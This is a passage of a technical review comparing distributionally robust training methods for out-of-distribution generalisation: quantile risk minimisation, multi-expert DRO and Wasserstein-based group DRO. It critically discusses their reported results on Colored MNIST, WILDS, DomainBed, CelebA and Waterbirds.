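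The effect of a large α is easiest to see if one fits a single normal distribution to the losses instead. The objective is then the mean loss plus z × s, where s is the standard deviation of the losses and z is the α-quantile of a standard normal distribution (1.28 for α = 0.9 and 2.33 for α = 0.99). As α approaches 1, z grows without limit, so training has to make the losses equal. This is close to V-REx, the version of risk extrapolation that penalises the variance of the losses, and it has the same weakness when some domains are noisier than others. Eastwood and colleagues analyse a linear example in which X₁ influences the target and the target influences X₂. If only the noise in X₂ varies between domains, requiring equal losses gives a model that relies on X₁, the cause. If only the noise in the target varies, it gives a model that relies on X₂, and if both vary, no linear model has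 equal losses.

A related objective, the superquantile, is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of domains. Minimising it is equivalent to group DRO with a cap on the weights, so that no domain gets more than 1/(1 − α) times its ordinary share. With five domains and α = 0.6, no weight can exceed one half, and the superquantile is the average of a model's two largest losses, which is 1.0 for model A and 1.15 for model B. The cap would rule out the extreme weights that may explain group DRO's failure on DomainNet, but Eastwood and colleagues use the superquantile only to relate the two methods and don't test it.

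### QRM on Colored MNIST

When the third domain of Colored MNIST is held out, a colour classifier averages 15% error on the two training domains, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, while a shape classifier has 25% error on both. The single-curve formula therefore gives the shape classifier the lower risk when z exceeds 1.41, which corresponds to α above about 0.92. Eastwood and colleagues trained a small network on the two domains and measured its accuracy on the third. They started either from random weights or from a network already trained with ERM.

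| Method | From random weights | After ERM training |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Group DRO | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| V-REx | 55.2% | 71.6% |
| QRM | 53.4% | 71.4% |

QRM ties with V-REx and comes close to the 72.1% that ERM reaches on greyscale images. But these runs used values of α between 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which correspond to z between about 14 and 45. Two domains are too few to estimate such probabilities, so α serves here as a penalty strength. Eastwood and colleagues also used images from the test domain to choose every method's settings.

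On this dataset, QRM trades accuracy on the training domains, where colour predicts the label better than shape, for a large gain on the third domain.

### Tail losses on WILDS

The wildlife photographs of iWildCam suit QRM better, with 243 training cameras and 48 unseen test cameras. For each model, Eastwood and colleagues report the distribution of losses over the test cameras:

| Method | Average | Median | 90% quantile | 99% quantile | Worst camera |
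|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| QRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| QRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| QRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Group DRO has a higher loss than ERM in every column, including the worst camera. QRM with any of these values of α has a lower loss than either in every column, so it improves both the average and the tail. The choice of α still matters, because with α = 0.25 the average loss was 2.03, higher than group DRO's.

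The gain may overstate the benefit of QRM. QRM started from a fully trained ERM network and continued training, with a search over learning rates as low as 10⁻⁸. The comparison doesn't include an ERM network trained for the same extra time at the same learning rates, so extra training could account for part of the difference. Accuracy also improved much less than loss. At α = 0.9, the average loss fell by 25%, but average accuracy on unseen cameras rose only from 71.5% to 73.3%, and macro F1 from 30.6 to 32.9. Much of the drop in loss may therefore come from less confident mistakes. The 99% quantile is also fragile, because with 48 cameras it depends on the two hardest ones.

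Results on OGB-MolPCBA, a WILDS dataset of molecules, look more like a trade-off. With QRM at α = 0.99, the highest loss on any test domain fell from 16.04 under ERM to 7.16, while the average rose from 0.051 to 0.053. The 43,793 test domains average 3.6 molecules each, so the highest loss may depend on a few molecules. The 90% quantile, which is far more stable, fell from 0.13 to 0.11. The published quantiles for group DRO on this dataset are identical to those for iWildCam, apparently through a copying error, so they can't serve as a comparison. Group DRO's average precision was 22.3, against 27.3 for ERM and 27.4 for QRM at α = 0.99.

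### QRM on DomainBed

On DomainBed, Eastwood and colleagues ran QRM with the standard search of 20 settings and three repeats, drawing α between 0.5 and 0.99. They took the figures for the other methods from DomainBed's published tables. The table gives held-out accuracy under training-domain validation, and its right-hand column gives the lowest accuracy over the held-out domains.

| Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | QRM, average | ERM, lowest | Group DRO, lowest | QRM, lowest |
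|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 63.7% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 84.4% | 86.5% | 79.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 52.4% | 52.7% | 56.0% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 43.2% | 47.8% | 35.7% | 36.4% | 38.8% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.3% | 41.0% | 12.2% | 9.3% | 12.9% |

QRM scores higher than group DRO in both columns on all five datasets. Its advantage over ERM is less certain. On VLCS, its average is 0.3 points higher than ERM's, less than half a standard error, and its lowest accuracy is 0.6 points lower. The gains in average accuracy on PACS and Office-Home are over three standard errors each, but they shrink to 1.7 and 0.9 under the oracle rule. Under that rule, the averages over all five datasets are 65.1% for QRM and 65.0% for ERM.

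QRM recovers the accuracy that group DRO loses on DomainNet, but this may have little to do with quantiles. Each QRM run starts with roughly 300 to 3,200 steps of ordinary ERM training and then continues at a learning rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. A network that starts as an ERM model and changes slowly will probably score about the same as ERM, and QRM's average on DomainNet is within 0.1 points of ERM's. Giving group DRO the same start and low learning rate would test this explanation. That start barely helped group DRO on Colored MNIST, but its objective favours the wrong feature there, which may not be the problem on DomainNet.

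### Estimating a quantile from three domains

When DomainBed holds out one of the four VLCS collections, QRM has to estimate a quantile from three losses. If domains are random draws, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three training losses fall below the true 90% quantile. It takes 29 training domains to have a 95% chance that at least one loss is above that quantile.

For a fixed model, the inequality behind Eastwood and colleagues' generalisation bound gives a margin of error for the estimated share of domains below any given loss. At 95% confidence, the margin is 78 percentage points with three domains and 9 points with 243. A margin of 5 points requires about 740 domains. The margins are wider for a trained model because training has already fitted it to those same domains.

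With so few losses, the quantile depends heavily on the assumed curve. For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5, the 99% quantile is 2.32 under a single bell curve and 2.59 under the default smoothing. Three losses are too few to show which is closer to the true value. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that tail performance can't be compared meaningfully on datasets with four or six domains. They say that with few domains, α still controls how cautious the model is but no longer has a precise meaning as a probability.

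More domains would help only if they were representative. The four collections in VLCS are not a random sample, and the test hospital in Camelyon17 was chosen because its slides looked unusual. Eastwood and colleagues propose sampling domains at random, for example by training with the desired α on 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and then using the model in all US hospitals. This would give α its intended meaning, as long as the hospitals didn't change afterwards.

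### One classifier per domain

Group DRO asks one classifier to serve every domain, which is hard if the best decision rule differs between them. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), split the network into a shared feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and m small classifiers, one for each training domain or group. Let R_ij be the average loss of classifier i on data from domain j. Multi-expert DRO minimises

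(R₁₁ + R₂₂ + … + R_mm) + γ × (largest R_ij over all m² pairings).

The sum in the first bracket is the specialisation term, which keeps each classifier good on its own domain. The second part, weighted by γ, penalises the worst result of any classifier on any domain. The algorithm finds this maximum as group DRO does, but with a weight for each pairing of classifier and domain instead of each domain, so three domains need nine weights.

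The domain is unknown at test time, so Jeong and colleagues cannot pick the matching classifier. By default, they average the classifiers' outputs before choosing a class. Alternatively, they train a gating network that computes a weight for each classifier from the image's features. This option requires validation data with domain labels.

Averaging undoes much of the flexibility of having several classifiers. If they are linear, the average of their outputs is the output of one linear classifier with averaged parameters, which training with group DRO could also produce. Any improvement must then come from better features or a better choice of parameters. In the first section's two-domain example, with losses t² and (t − 1)² + 0.5, multi-expert DRO with γ = 1 gives classifiers at t = 0.47 and t = 0.89. Their average is 0.68, between ERM's 0.5 and group DRO's 0.75. The average and worst losses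 there are 0.53 and 0.60, so the method here only gives another point on the trade-off between ERM and group DRO. A gating network could do better, because it can treat images from the two domains differently.

The m² pairings also add no new data, because every R_ij uses images from a training domain, so the objective still doesn't cover any domain outside the mixtures. On Colored MNIST with the third domain held out, colour has lower error than shape in both the specialisation term (10% + 20% against 25% + 25%) and the worst pairing (20% against 25%), so multi-expert DRO would choose colour for every γ. Jeong and colleagues do prove that the features become equally informative about the label in every domain if each classifier is nearly optimal on its own domain and does equally well on the others. Domains with unequal noise or different misleading cues can easily violate that condition.

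### Multi-expert DRO on CelebA and Waterbirds

Jeong and colleagues first compared the methods by training a ResNet-50 with the usual four groups and the strong penalties from Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. The last row of the table adds Sagawa and colleagues' tuned results for group DRO.

| Method | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
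| ERM | 95.9% | 39.2% | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Group DRO | 93.7% | 85.7% | 96.1% | 84.1% |
| Multi-expert DRO | 92.2% | 89.4% | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Group DRO, tuned | 92.9% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Compared with group DRO in the same experiment, multi-expert DRO scores 3.7 points higher in the worst group on CelebA but 1.5 points lower on average. On Waterbirds, it scores 2.2 points higher in the worst group and 1.9 points lower on average. Both CelebA differences are over three standard errors, while both Waterbirds differences are under two.

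Multi-expert DRO also doesn't clearly reach a combination of average and worst-group accuracy that group DRO can't. On CelebA, the tuned version of group DRO is within a point of it on both measures. On Waterbirds, group DRO does better. It scored 93.7% on average and 90.5% in the worst group with the allowance for small groups, and 96.6% and 84.6% without it. Classifying a random 17% of images with the second version and the rest with the first would match multi-expert DRO's average of 94.2%, with at least 89.5% in the worst group instead of 86.3%. The results come from separate experiments, but the gap is large enough to suggest that using several classifiers adds little here beyond tuning group DRO.

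A wider test used eight datasets from the benchmark in Yang and colleagues' *Change is Hard*. Mean worst-group accuracy was 67.4% for group DRO, 69.5% for multi-expert DRO and 70.0% with a gating network. To check whether the gain came simply from averaging several classifiers, Jeong and colleagues also trained group DRO with as many classifiers, differing only in their random starting weights. That version reached 67.8%, so averaging explains little of the gain overall. It explains more on the two familiar datasets:

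| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% |
| Group DRO with several classifiers | 81.1% | 90.2% |
| Multi-expert DRO | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| ERM with reweighted groups | 86.9% | 89.7% |

Reweighted ERM beats multi-expert DRO on Waterbirds, and its mean over the eight datasets is 68.7%, less than a point below that of multi-expert DRO. Jeong and colleagues don't report average accuracy in this comparison, so it can't show whether multi-expert DRO improves the trade-off.

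### Multi-expert DRO on unseen domains

Jeong and colleagues tested the method on unseen domains using three WILDS datasets, and took the other methods' results on those datasets from earlier work. They did not test it on VLCS or any other DomainBed dataset.

| Dataset and score | ERM | Group DRO | Multi-expert DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 70.8% (84.2% pretrained) | 68.4% | 87.8% (pretrained) |
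| iWildCam, macro F1 | 31.0 | 23.9 | 31.5 |
| PovertyMap, overall correlation | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| PovertyMap, lower of urban and rural | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Multi-expert DRO beat group DRO by 19.4 points on Camelyon17, mostly because it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining alone raised ERM from 70.8% to 84.2%. Multi-expert DRO's lead over pretrained ERM is 3.6 points, or 4.0 standard errors over ten runs, which still looks like a real improvement. The comparison doesn't include pretrained group DRO, so one can't tell how much the extra classifiers contributed.

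On iWildCam, the method recovers nearly all the performance that group DRO lost but doesn't clearly beat ERM. Jeong and colleagues used data augmentation and reduced the step size for the weights from 0.01 to 0.0001 because this made training more stable. Over about 100,000 steps, a lasting difference of 0.1 between two losses would multiply the ratio of their weights by e¹⁰⁰ at the larger step size but only by e, or about 2.7, at the smaller one. Group DRO might also regain much of its lost performance with the smaller step size.

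PovertyMap is the only one of these datasets with both an average and a worst-case score, and multi-expert DRO improves both. It leads group DRO by 3.3 standard errors on the lower of the urban and rural correlations and by 1.5 on the overall correlation. Its gains over ERM on both measures are small enough to be noise. The method therefore seems to improve on group DRO's trade-off between average and worst-case performance on this dataset, while on CelebA and Waterbirds it mostly exchanges one for the other.

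### Uncertainty within each group

Both methods take each domain's training data as a fair sample of that domain. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, drop this assumption. For each group, they define a set of distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the group's data. This distance measures how far data points must move to turn one distribution into another. A group's loss is its highest loss over that set, and training minimises the largest of these group losses.

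The algorithm shifts each training example in the direction that raises its loss, with a penalty for the distance moved. It computes the group losses from the shifted examples, updates the group weights as in group DRO, and then updates the model. Sagawa and colleagues address a similar problem by adding a fixed amount, C/√n_g, to the loss of small groups. Shifting the examples, by contrast, changes what the model learns from each group, even when there is only one group.

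Konti and colleagues test the 2025 method on financial data with a small network, so its effect on the image benchmarks is unknown. The method's set of test distributions contains all of group DRO's mixtures and more, so it is more cautious than group DRO and would probably have somewhat lower average accuracy when the data don't shift. It could help with a new domain that is close to a training domain, such as a hospital that uses a slightly different stain. A set wide enough to reach from photographs to quick drawings would probably contain so many other distributions that the model couldn't do well on any of them.
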